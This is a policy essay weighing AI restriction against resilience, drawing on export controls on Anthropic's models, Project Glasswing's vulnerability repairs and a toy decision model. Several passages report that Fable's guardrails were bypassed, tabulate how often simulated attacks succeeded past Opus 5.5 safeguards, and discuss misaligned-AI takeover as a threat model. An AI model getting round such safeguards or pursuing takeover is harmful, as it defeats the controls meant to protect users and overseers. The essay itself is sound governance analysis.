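Several of these threats call for both restriction and defence, but a government needs very different things for each. To restrict AI, officials need legal power over companies, most of which would prefer not to be regulated. Defence requires money and the work of thousands of hospitals, utilities and local agencies. Both strategies can also limit some of people's freedom, though most of the debate about this has focused on restriction.

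### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of what they call an extraordinary intervention:

- It is *precautionary*. Officials restrict an activity because of harm they expect, before anyone has shown that the harm happens.
- It *burdens people who aren't responsible*. The restriction falls on a company that makes a useful tool, when the harm would come from a criminal who misuses it.
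- It *bypasses normal process*. A president uses an emergency declaration or an executive order where a legislature would usually pass a law.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan apply this test fairly leniently. They call export controls on chips modest because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. They also rank voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale.

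The export control on Anthropic, which came a few weeks after their essay, scores much higher. The government acted because Amazon had found a way around Fable's guardrails, which is a reason to expect harm. The burden fell on Anthropic, its foreign staff and its customers. The third mark is less clear, because the Commerce Department used existing powers. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case of the US applying export-control law directly to AI models, so Congress had hardly had a chance to debate that use.

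The emergency controls on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days, but some of their effects may last longer, because they gave officials a say over future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and later models, and to report any malicious activity.

The three marks help compare restrictions, but they don't separate restriction from resilience as neatly as Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make DNA to screen orders, and governments to track who has dangerous materials. Those measures are precautionary, and they burden researchers who have done nothing wrong. They are probably still worthwhile, because the burden is small and the possible harm is a pandemic. Someone who wants to restrict AI models for the same reason can make the same argument, but has to show that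 the restriction would work and that its burden is tolerable.

### From chips to open models to research

Kapoor and Narayanan also think a modest restriction will expand. Chip controls can't keep a dangerous capability from criminals while open models trail the best ones by only months. A government determined to keep the capability scarce then has to restrict open models, and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Doing so requires a licensing system with continuing authority over releases, and the government may soon be deciding which research people can publish. Governments would have to keep extending an AI regime, whereas they didn't have to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation regime every few years.

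The controls would spread because the state has to watch more people as a capability gets cheaper, as in Toner's comparison with a bomb that needs less uranium every year. Buterin quotes an extreme scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Few supporters of restriction want anything like this, but Toner says that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution, and she advises those who don't want it to avoid implying it.

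Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) answers people who had called Plan A a "global panopticon" and lists what the plan would require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against hackers, and those that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually the US or China could halt the chips remotely.

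Alexander separates the direct cost of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. The direct cost of chip rules would be a rise in chip prices of perhaps a few percent, when the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year anyway. Enforcement can do much more damage. The American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and to drug cartels abroad. But he thinks chip rules would be more like those for Xanax, an anxiety drug that can be addictive. The US registers and inspects the factories and pharmacies, and pharmacies record every sale. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. His rough guess is that the rules would move chip-making from around the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for how annoying its regulation is, though a chip expert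 he consulted thought the industry would start from the 20th percentile.

The comparison is fair for chip factories, which are few and hard to hide, but it is too optimistic about what happens to the chips once they leave. Smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of them into China, and rules for foreign buyers quickly get complicated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Biden administration's diffusion framework as a simple idea with complex rules. The framework capped chip exports to most countries, and data-centre companies could exceed the caps only if they met strict security standards and extensive reporting requirements. China's cooperation would make Plan A's rules easier to enforce, but the US would still need many other countries to help.

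Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Ordinary devices don't contain an H100, which costs about $40,000, and training a frontier model on them would take a noticeable share of the world's supply. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, which at present rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander thinks a redesign is more likely and would make production limits unnecessary.

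This is a mild version of the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict, because the rules would extend to things that nearly everyone owns once rules for data centres were no longer enough. It might also come sooner than Alexander expects. Plan A estimates that a secret project would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a hundredth, that share would fall to 0.05–0.1%, and capping production at twice today's level would do little to stop such a project.

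The two sides are mostly discussing different restrictions. The escalation argument works well against attempts to permanently keep a fixed capability from all dangerous people, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose to do with AI help on pathogens. Alexander's point about factories doesn't solve their problem, because a terrorist can download a model that somebody else trained. His reply works for limits on frontier training lasting about a decade, since inspectors can concentrate on large data centres for as long as dangerous training needs them.

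Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about open models is right even for Plan A, under which the US and China would stop companies from training new open models after 2030. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, but adds that it might be a small one, because the newest open models already cost over $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion might not give the result away. Nobody would search people's computers for old models. Plan A would require companies to publish their research methods, while the MIRI draft would ban research on more capable general AI. Whether the last step of the escalation happens therefore depends on which treaty governments choose.

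AI companies already carry out some of the most personal surveillance in AI by monitoring their users, and this doesn't involve chips. After a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it. A company can't watch for misuse without looking at what people type, so the safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are in this respect more intrusive than a treaty that stops training runs. Plan A would have consumer AI services keep no user data.

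### Resilience needs a working government

Resilience requires a lot of ordinary government work, though no extraordinary powers. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and agencies have to work together, build early-warning systems and get information quickly to the people who run hospitals and power grids. They say the federal government isn't known for doing this well, because decades of added procedure have given too many people the chance to block a decision. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that most sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

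They think this weakness in government makes restriction tempting. A president can act alone to restrict a company, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, and it feels fair to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Weak government may therefore lead to more restriction, whereas it would lead to less if people restricted AI only when they thought they could govern it well.

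In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that a few weeks may have been enough for Mozilla to patch its software, but vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance take much longer to prepare. If civilian agencies haven't prepared, officials facing a dangerous model may have no option except to ban it. The military and intelligence agencies, which tend to prefer secrecy and central control, would probably take over. After Mythos, some officials were already considering strict licensing, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted companies to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

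Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start by expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which they call the government's deepest source of AI expertise. They want it to prepare tests for open models now, so that a ban isn't the default. Congress would eventually have to supply money and hiring powers, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought it unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026.

Calling AI ungovernable supports a switch from restriction to resilience only if the reason lies in the technology. If the reason is that anyone can copy a file, resilience is still possible, since a backup generator works however many copies there are. But someone who calls AI ungovernable because Congress is gridlocked and agencies can't hire experts has also given a reason to expect that resilience measures, such as new computers for rural hospitals, won't happen.

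In practice, people mix the two kinds of reason. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a nonproliferation treaty for AI would fail because the nuclear one did. The world had five recognised nuclear states when governments ratified that treaty, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article adds that Chinese hackers have already used a hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and argues that America should stay ahead in finding and fixing flaws.

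The hacking of Taiwan concerns technology and doesn't weaken the case for better defences. The nuclear record concerns international institutions, and the US doesn't need a treaty to protect its own power companies. The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than the article suggests. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, to four new states in more than half a century, and by the article's own account most American allies held back because they trusted the US to defend them. The technology was therefore controlled, even if not by the treaty.

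Resilience can also survive bad national government better than a treaty can. Toner takes some comfort in how many people and organizations can help, including local governments and start-ups. A city can buy generators for its hospitals without waiting for Congress, but it can't build up the country's capacity to make vaccines, and poor towns are the least able to pay for such measures themselves.

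### Who ends up with the power

By May 2026 the US Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the designation stood, contractors such as Amazon would have to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that the department was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic, since no army wants a supplier that can switch off its equipment, but he objects to its threat to destroy the company.

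The government did this without a licensing law. With one, it could also hold up a company's next model and give safety as the reason. Gold reported that OpenAI said in June that government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported extensive safety testing but didn't like the government "picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the supply-chain case makes the worry reasonable.

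Leaving the companies alone could concentrate power too. The AI Futures Project expects that if the race continues and somebody aligns a superintelligence, a tiny group, perhaps one person, will control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Plan A is meant to prevent this. It predicts that with published research and a shared limit on capabilities, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035.

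Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban on open models without the duty to publish research. This seems to be the plan's most serious danger to liberty. The measures that concentrate power are also the easiest for a government to justify on security grounds, and it could pass them without China's agreement.

Buterin worries about state control but also about insecurity, because where attack is easy, somebody can offer to protect everyone and then never give up control. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a small precedent, in which a wave of terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped to expand government surveillance in the United States. They cite it as a case where society accepted more state power because of a new technology, but it also supports Buterin's fear.

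Anyone who cares mainly about liberty should therefore compare a restriction with what a frightened government would do after a catastrophe. Inspecting data centres affects a few companies, whereas emergency rule after an engineered plague would affect everyone. The comparison favours restriction only if the restriction would prevent the catastrophe. If a capability will soon be cheap, controls on it may not prevent an attack, and people could end up living under both the controls and the emergency powers that follow the attack.

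Defence can also intrude on people, since it requires monitoring networks and looking for outbreaks. In Buterin's story set in 2042, thousands of volunteers share readings from their air sensors, and cryptography limits what anyone else can learn from the data. A government building such a system during an epidemic might not protect privacy as carefully.

### The strategies compared

Plan A requires harder cooperation between governments than the other strategies do. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed. Alexander doesn't expect governments to adopt it before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the danger will be too obvious to miss.

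| Strategy | Who must cooperate | Speed | Intrusiveness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Chip makers, leading developers, and every government whose companies could release a dangerous model | Days for an order against one company, a year or more for chip tracking | Limited at first, but grows as the capability gets cheaper | Suddenly, when someone steals or publishes the weights |
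| Verified treaty | The US and China, then other countries with many chips | Years | High for chip companies and AI developers, and for researchers under the MIRI draft; low for others while training needs large data centres | The two governments never agree, nobody punishes a violation, or a hidden project succeeds |
| Resilience | Legislatures, many agencies, hospitals, utilities and software maintainers | Hours or days for a patch, years for old equipment and vaccine factories | Mostly low, with some monitoring of networks, materials and disease | Usually in one place at a time, where money or staff ran out; everywhere if an attack has no defence |
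| Defensive acceleration with wide access | Inventors, funders, and the people who install the technology | At once for an open release, years for most defences | Low, if the monitoring protects privacy | Attackers use the shared capability before the defences are ready, and nobody can recall it |

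## Using temporary restriction to build defences

A company or government can also combine restriction with defence by limiting access to a dangerous capability for some months and using that time to prepare for its spread. To choose this strategy, it need only judge that the leading developers can control who uses their newest models until others catch up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview as a way to gain time for such preparation.

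### When a buffer opens and closes

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before anyone has built a model that can do it. It ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Developers can prolong the buffer by keeping new models private and delaying open equivalents. Researchers can start it earlier by improving forecasts of particular abilities, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner favours both approaches, and to prepare for AI-assisted hacking she would use the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive products on the newest models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

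A forecast helps only the people who hear about it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if a developer isn't required to report dangerous biological abilities in its next model, its executives may hesitate to approach a government that makes decisions on the spur of the moment. The developer's staff could then use the buffer to prepare, but the hospitals and vaccine makers who need the time most could not.

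### A timetable for three defenders

Suppose researchers forecast in month 0 that AI will soon be able to break into a certain kind of computer network. In month 6, a company finishes a model that can do it and gives access only to vetted defenders. In month 10, another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, so the buffer lasts ten months. The four-month gap between the two models is close to the measured lag of open models, but the other figures, including the repair times in the table, are invented for illustration.

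| Defender | Time needed | If work starts at the forecast | If work starts at the restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser developer | 1 month, using the new model | Has to wait for the model | Finishes in month 7, 3 months early |
| Water utility | 9 months | Finishes in month 9, 1 month early | Finishes in month 15, 5 months late |
| Hospital group | 18 months | Finishes in month 18, 8 months late | Finishes in month 24, 14 months late |

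The browser developer is safe with a short restriction alone. The utility is safe only if it acts on the forecast, before anyone can show its managers a working attack. The hospital group is late in both cases. To protect it by delay alone, governments would have to stretch the four-month gap to twelve months, even if the hospitals started work on the day of the forecast. That is about the most the American and Chinese governments could plausibly achieve together. The hospitals would do better to spend the first ten months on backups and on disconnecting the machines they can't replace in time.

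A defender who starts work when a forecast comes out gains as much time from an earlier forecast as from an equal delay in open release. But many managers will wait until they see a real model, and only the delay gives them more time to prepare.

### What Project Glasswing repaired

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is probably the best-documented attempt to use such a buffer. Its eleven outside launch partners included the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April.

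The protected period then ended in stages. In May, AISI's tests put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly level with the first version of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which gave abilities like those of Mythos to anyone who could get past its guardrails. Open-weight models took longer, but later in the year GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The protected period lasted between about one month and half a year or more, depending on which of these models one counts. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail by 6 to 12 months.

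Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that over 9,300 patches had been released, or about 7% of the flaws found. That percentage is rough because the partner figures come from 33 survey reports and organisations sorted their findings differently, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes.

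The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and by 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without an outside review, and knew of 629 patches, which protect only the users who install them. There was about one patch for every eight reported flaws, although some of the reports were only days old.

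In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Anthropic's higher figure of 629 covers all the patches it knows of, but repair is slow by either count.

Companies have been much faster with their own code. In three weeks, business customers used a generally available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own software, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Amodei says Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google has patched a group of Chrome flaws, tracked under 62 numbers, that Anthropic had reported.

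The volunteers also face false alarms. In October Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source projects, which sends maintainers findings that no person has checked. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still awaiting a decision. The outside reviewers filter out most false alarms, but there are too few reviewers.

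### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In May it offered defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, which The Hacker News (2026) said was being withheld from the public because of concerns about misuse.

OpenAI took the same approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking risk. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said at launch that it planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through Daybreak. To judge whether defenders are using this time well, outsiders would need to know how many flaws they have reported and fixed. Anthropic publishes this kind of count for open-source software.

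### Whether a few months are enough

In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. Anthropic (2026) partly agrees. When it started a new programme for critical infrastructure in October, it said that its partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

The time available for each repair is also getting shorter. Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually keeps it secret for 90 days so that the maintainers can fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws the company reports from January 2027. The reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, is that when one model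 can find a flaw, another increasingly can too. Google's security researchers plan to cut their 90-day period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation. Between early September and early November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's own models may have found some of these flaws twice, but somebody else probably found others first.

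Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic in May to slow down its reports. Anthropic will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. This gives a power company more time before the details become public, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding the flaw independently.

A buffer can still be valuable if it ends before the repairs are finished, because defenders can start with the flaws that would do the most damage. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that speed, a four-month buffer is long enough for a well-staffed project to fix its worst flaws. Vaccines and stockpiles against pathogens take much longer to prepare, so most of the useful time has to come from the forecast.

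Developers can also make a buffer less likely to end early by protecting their models' weights, because a theft may end it suddenly. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

### Who counts as a defender

Glasswing started with some of the world's richest companies, which already had good security teams. Early access might also help CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks commercially, since they sell protection against the kind of attack that Mythos makes easier. Giving Apple a better model does not make a rural hospital with old computers any safer.

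Anthropic answers that the partners maintain software that many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anyone who installs a partner's patch benefits, even if they are not a partner. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that in May Anthropic also dropped confidentiality terms that had stopped partners from publishing what they found.

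This works well for a hospital that updates its software promptly but does little for one that can't. The programme for critical infrastructure suits such organisations better because it sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect power, water and transport systems. But it began six months after Glasswing, so the operators who probably needed the most time started last.

Anthropic also decides who qualifies for access. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). To check the safeguards, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each.

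| Access | Who can apply | Review | Attempts that succeeded, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone, without applying | None | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems with the owner's permission | A few weeks | 34 |
| Specialized | A few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like | Jointly with the US government | About 34, with no safeguards |

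The access levels greatly affect what a defender can do. An independent tester can't get Red Team access, however skilled, yet might be the only kind of tester a small utility can afford. A foreign company that tests its own country's power grid needs approval from an American company working with the American government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the White House reportedly held up wider access to Mythos earlier in the year, partly because computing power was scarce. A genuine defender can therefore have to wait for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness.

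The reply is that somebody has to make these decisions quickly, and few public agencies have the expertise. Anthropic knows what its models can do and can see how customers use them. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from applicants a company had turned down. That would be a modest improvement that wouldn't require Congress to create a licensing system.

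### When a temporary limit stays

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted all its users to use models like Mythos safely. Six months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) extended the three levels of access to future models, making a special arrangement for one model the normal way to release all of them. Its public models continued to block most hacking work. By contrast, Buterin's proposed hardware pause would have a stated length of one or two years.

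A programme can be permanent even though each of its limits is temporary, as long as the company relaxes its limits on old abilities once others have them. Each new model may bring new abilities and therefore need a new buffer. The ordinary version of Opus 5.5 currently refuses the simulated attacks at the first prompt, which is reasonable while no open-weight model can carry them out. Once one can, criminals will use that model, and the block will mainly inconvenience honest users.

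A company could guard against this by saying in advance what would end each limit. For example, it could commit to lifting the block on a set of tasks once an open-weight model completes most of them, unless it publishes a new reason to keep the block. Governments could do the same with export controls. Each limit would then last only as long as it gave defenders an advantage, and anyone could check whether it should have ended.

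### Signs of a wasted buffer

If attackers use flaws that defenders had already found, that is strong evidence that somebody wasted the time the restriction provided. VulnCheck has identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks that used two of them. That so few are known to have been used is encouraging but hard to interpret, because users may have installed the patches in time or the flaws may never have been much use to attackers. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity leans towards the second explanation and suspects that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

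Unpatched flaws could help settle this. If open-weight models become able to find and exploit them but attackers still don't, Garrity is probably right. If such attacks become common, the danger was real and the repairs came too late.

A growing backlog of unfixed flaws is an earlier warning. Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while VulnCheck counted 15 more fixes. Even if the true number of fixes was several times higher, defenders were falling further behind while other companies' models caught up.

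Neither measure covers hospitals and utilities that run old software. A government could have an AI model try to break into a sample of them, with their consent, at the start and end of a buffer. If the model gets in as easily the second time, the delay has helped software companies but not the weakest targets. The AI-assisted attacks in Britain this autumn exploited known weaknesses, which is indirect evidence that at least some organisations had done little to strengthen their defences since April.

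## Choosing when the verdict is uncertain

Officials have to divide a budget between restriction and defence before they know whether a restriction will hold. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against two obvious approaches, compromising and relying on probability estimates. They think compromise is unlikely to work because some measures that would help contain a superintelligence make ordinary AI risks worse, and some that reduce ordinary risks would make containment harder. They distrust probability estimates because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past car accidents that insurers use, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

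A simple model can show how precisely a government needs to know the chance that a restriction will hold, even though it may well be impossible to calculate that chance.

### A model with invented numbers

Let *p* be the chance that restriction can hold long enough to matter. A government can put all its effort into restriction, all of it into defence, or half into each. The losses below are made up for illustration.

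| Strategy | Loss if restriction can hold | Loss if it can't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | 90 | 90 − 80p |
| Defend | 40 | 50 | 50 − 10p |
| Mix | 18 | 58 | 58 − 40p |

Restriction leads to a loss of 10 if it works and 90 if it fails, because nobody has prepared for failure. If p is the chance that it works, the expected loss is 10p + 90(1 − p), or 90 − 80p. Defending leads to about the same loss whether or not restriction would have worked.

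Defending alone is best when 50 − 10*p* is less than 58 − 40*p*, which is when *p* is below about 27%. Restricting alone is best above 80%, and mixing is best in between. With these losses, two officials who put the chance at 35% and 75% should both choose mixing, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. This weakens the objection to probabilities but doesn't remove it, since one forecaster might say 1% and another 50%, which would lead them to different strategies.

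A government can also choose without estimating *p*, by comparing each strategy's *regret*, which is how much more the government loses than it would have lost with the best strategy for its actual situation. If restriction can hold, a government that only defended loses 40 instead of 10, a regret of 30. If restriction can't hold, a government that only restricted loses 90 instead of 50, a regret of 40. Mixing has a regret of 8 in both cases, so a government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would mix.

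The model also shows the value of learning whether AI can be governed. At even odds, mixing restriction and defence has an expected loss of 38. A government that knew the answer in advance would restrict if AI could be governed and defend if it could not, losing 30 on average. Certainty is therefore worth 8, and a study that only reduced the uncertainty would be worth less.

These results depend on the mix working well. Suppose instead that half a restriction leaks almost as badly as none, and half a defence budget leaves most hospitals exposed, so that mixing loses 35 if restriction can hold and 80 if it can't. Mixing then beats defending only when *p* is above 86%, and beats restricting only when *p* is below 29%, so it is never the best choice. Its worst regret is 30, the same as for defending alone.

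In the case between these two, each half-effort achieves exactly half of what the full effort would. The mix then loses 25 or 70, and at best it ties with the other two strategies, when *p* is 57%. Hedging lowers the expected loss only if the combination achieves more than this. It might do so because the first money spent tends to do the most good, as when the first generators go to the hospitals that need them most. The larger gain would come from restriction and defence making each other more effective.

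### Whether restriction and defence help each other

The economists Ehrlich and Becker, in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), distinguished two ways to reduce a risk without buying insurance. *Self-protection* makes a bad event less likely, and *self-insurance* makes it less harmful. A lock on the front door is self-protection against burglary, and keeping the jewellery at the bank is self-insurance. Restricting a dangerous model is self-protection. A defensive strategy includes some of each, since a software patch makes a successful cyberattack less likely and a backup generator limits the harm if an attack cuts the power.

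When two measures reduce the same loss, each makes the other less valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that would cause 100 units of damage. Halving the chance prevents 5 units of expected damage. If better hospital care has already halved the damage an attack would do, halving the chance prevents only 2.5. Defence can therefore weaken the case for restriction, and some supporters of defence see this as an advantage. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society without adaptation has little choice but to restrict open models, while one that adapts can enjoy more of their benefits.

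Timing can reverse this. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its computers and attackers will get a capable model in two. A one-year delay closes the gap, but only if the hospital has already started replacing them. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the attack. In this case, the delay and the replacement each make the other more valuable.

People may also respond to one measure by neglecting the other. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Ehrlich and Becker's argument that insurance discourages people from protecting themselves when the insurer can't observe their efforts. An insurer that can observe them can give customers a reason to take care by charging careful ones less. A hospital manager who believes that the government is keeping dangerous models from criminals may likewise put off buying the new computers. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think nonproliferation draws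 attention away from defences nearer to the point of attack. The insurance example suggests a partial remedy. A government that restricts a model could require the operators it is protecting to report their repairs, and could subsidise those that finish on time.

Climate policy has the same tensions. A sea wall reduces the damage from each centimetre of sea-level rise, which makes cutting emissions slightly less urgent, and both need public money. But slower warming also gives engineers more time to build the walls. The comparison makes hedging look better than it is for some AI risks, because a country that halves its emissions reduces warming somewhat whatever other countries do. A restriction on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, may bind nineteen developers out of twenty and achieve almost nothing once the twentieth publishes its model's weights. The poor mix,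 with losses of 35 and 80, represents that case fairly well. A partial restriction does more at the frontier, because slowing the leading companies by some months delays the most advanced systems even if others continue behind them.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people can recover from every loss. Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to recover from a takeover by misaligned AI. On their view, defending when restriction could have held is much worse than the model assumes, because a halt would have prevented the takeover. We can represent this by raising the loss in that case from 40 to 400. If the government can only restrict or defend, restriction is the better choice under the original numbers when *p* is above 57%. With the higher loss, it is the better choice when *p* is above about 9%.

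If restriction can't hold, they would expect the takeover under either strategy, so it adds the same amount to both losses and doesn't affect the choice. Buterin would dispute that expectation, because he thinks good defences might deter an AI from attacking.

This reasoning goes too far when people treat the loss as infinite, because restriction then becomes the right choice even at odds of one in a billion. Kapoor and Narayanan note that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to produce absurd conclusions. They also object to putting every harm on one scale. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it is unclear how to quantify a violation of that principle.

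The model also assumes the same choices will be available next year. Scher and colleagues think restriction gets harder with every year of delay because there will be more chips in more places. In 2025 they doubted that any state had a large secret AI facility, but they expect governments to consider building one as they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as they assume, a rule that first covered clusters of 16 H100 chips would have to cover clusters of five after one year and pairs after two.

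Suppose a government could learn for certain whether restriction can hold by waiting a year. At even odds this knowledge is worth 8, so waiting looks sensible. But if the wait itself lowers the chance from 50% to 30%, the well-informed government has an expected loss of

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 38

which is exactly what it would have expected from mixing at once. If the chance falls any further, waiting is worse.

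Economists call the value of being able to decide later *option value*. Research on how to inspect chips has option value even for a government that doesn't want a treaty now. Without inspection tools, the government can only defend, and it loses 40 if restriction could have held. With them, it can restrict and lose only 10, assuming it has learned by then whether restriction can hold. The tools are therefore worth 30p, where p is the probability that restriction can hold, which comes to 15 at even odds and 3 at 10%. A cheap research programme can therefore be worth funding even if restriction is probably impossible.

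The model's most serious omission is that *p* depends on what governments do. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about the race between the US and China. Export controls can make it harder for China to catch up, and whether China races at all depends partly on how difficult its leaders think catching up would be. A government that puts *p* at 20% should only defend, with an expected loss of 48. If spending on inspectors and diplomacy would raise *p* to 50%, its expected loss would fall to 38, so the spending is worth up to 10. A government that treats the 20% as fixed won't spend the money, and when it later finds that restriction is impossible, it will take this as confirmation of its original estimate.

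The opposite mistake is to trust control so much that one neglects defence, which leads to more harm when a restriction fails.

Because of these gaps, a government may do better to test a strategy against many possible futures than to look for the best strategy at a single value of *p*. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend something close to this, which they call robustness. They prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Lawfare, recommends writing a plan as a detailed scenario and having someone try to break it. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese rehearsal, the player commanding the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know,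 and the Japanese lost the battle. A test like this is useful only if the people in charge are willing to change the plan.

### When an unlikely plan deserves effort

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", though according to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

But the figure is the chance that something like Plan A happens, and it is a poor guide to how much good a year's work on the plan would do. A low chance is a reason to give up only if nobody can change it. Suppose Plan A would avoid a loss of 60 compared with whatever happens otherwise. A programme that raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12% is worth 1.2, and so is one that raises it from 50% to 52%.

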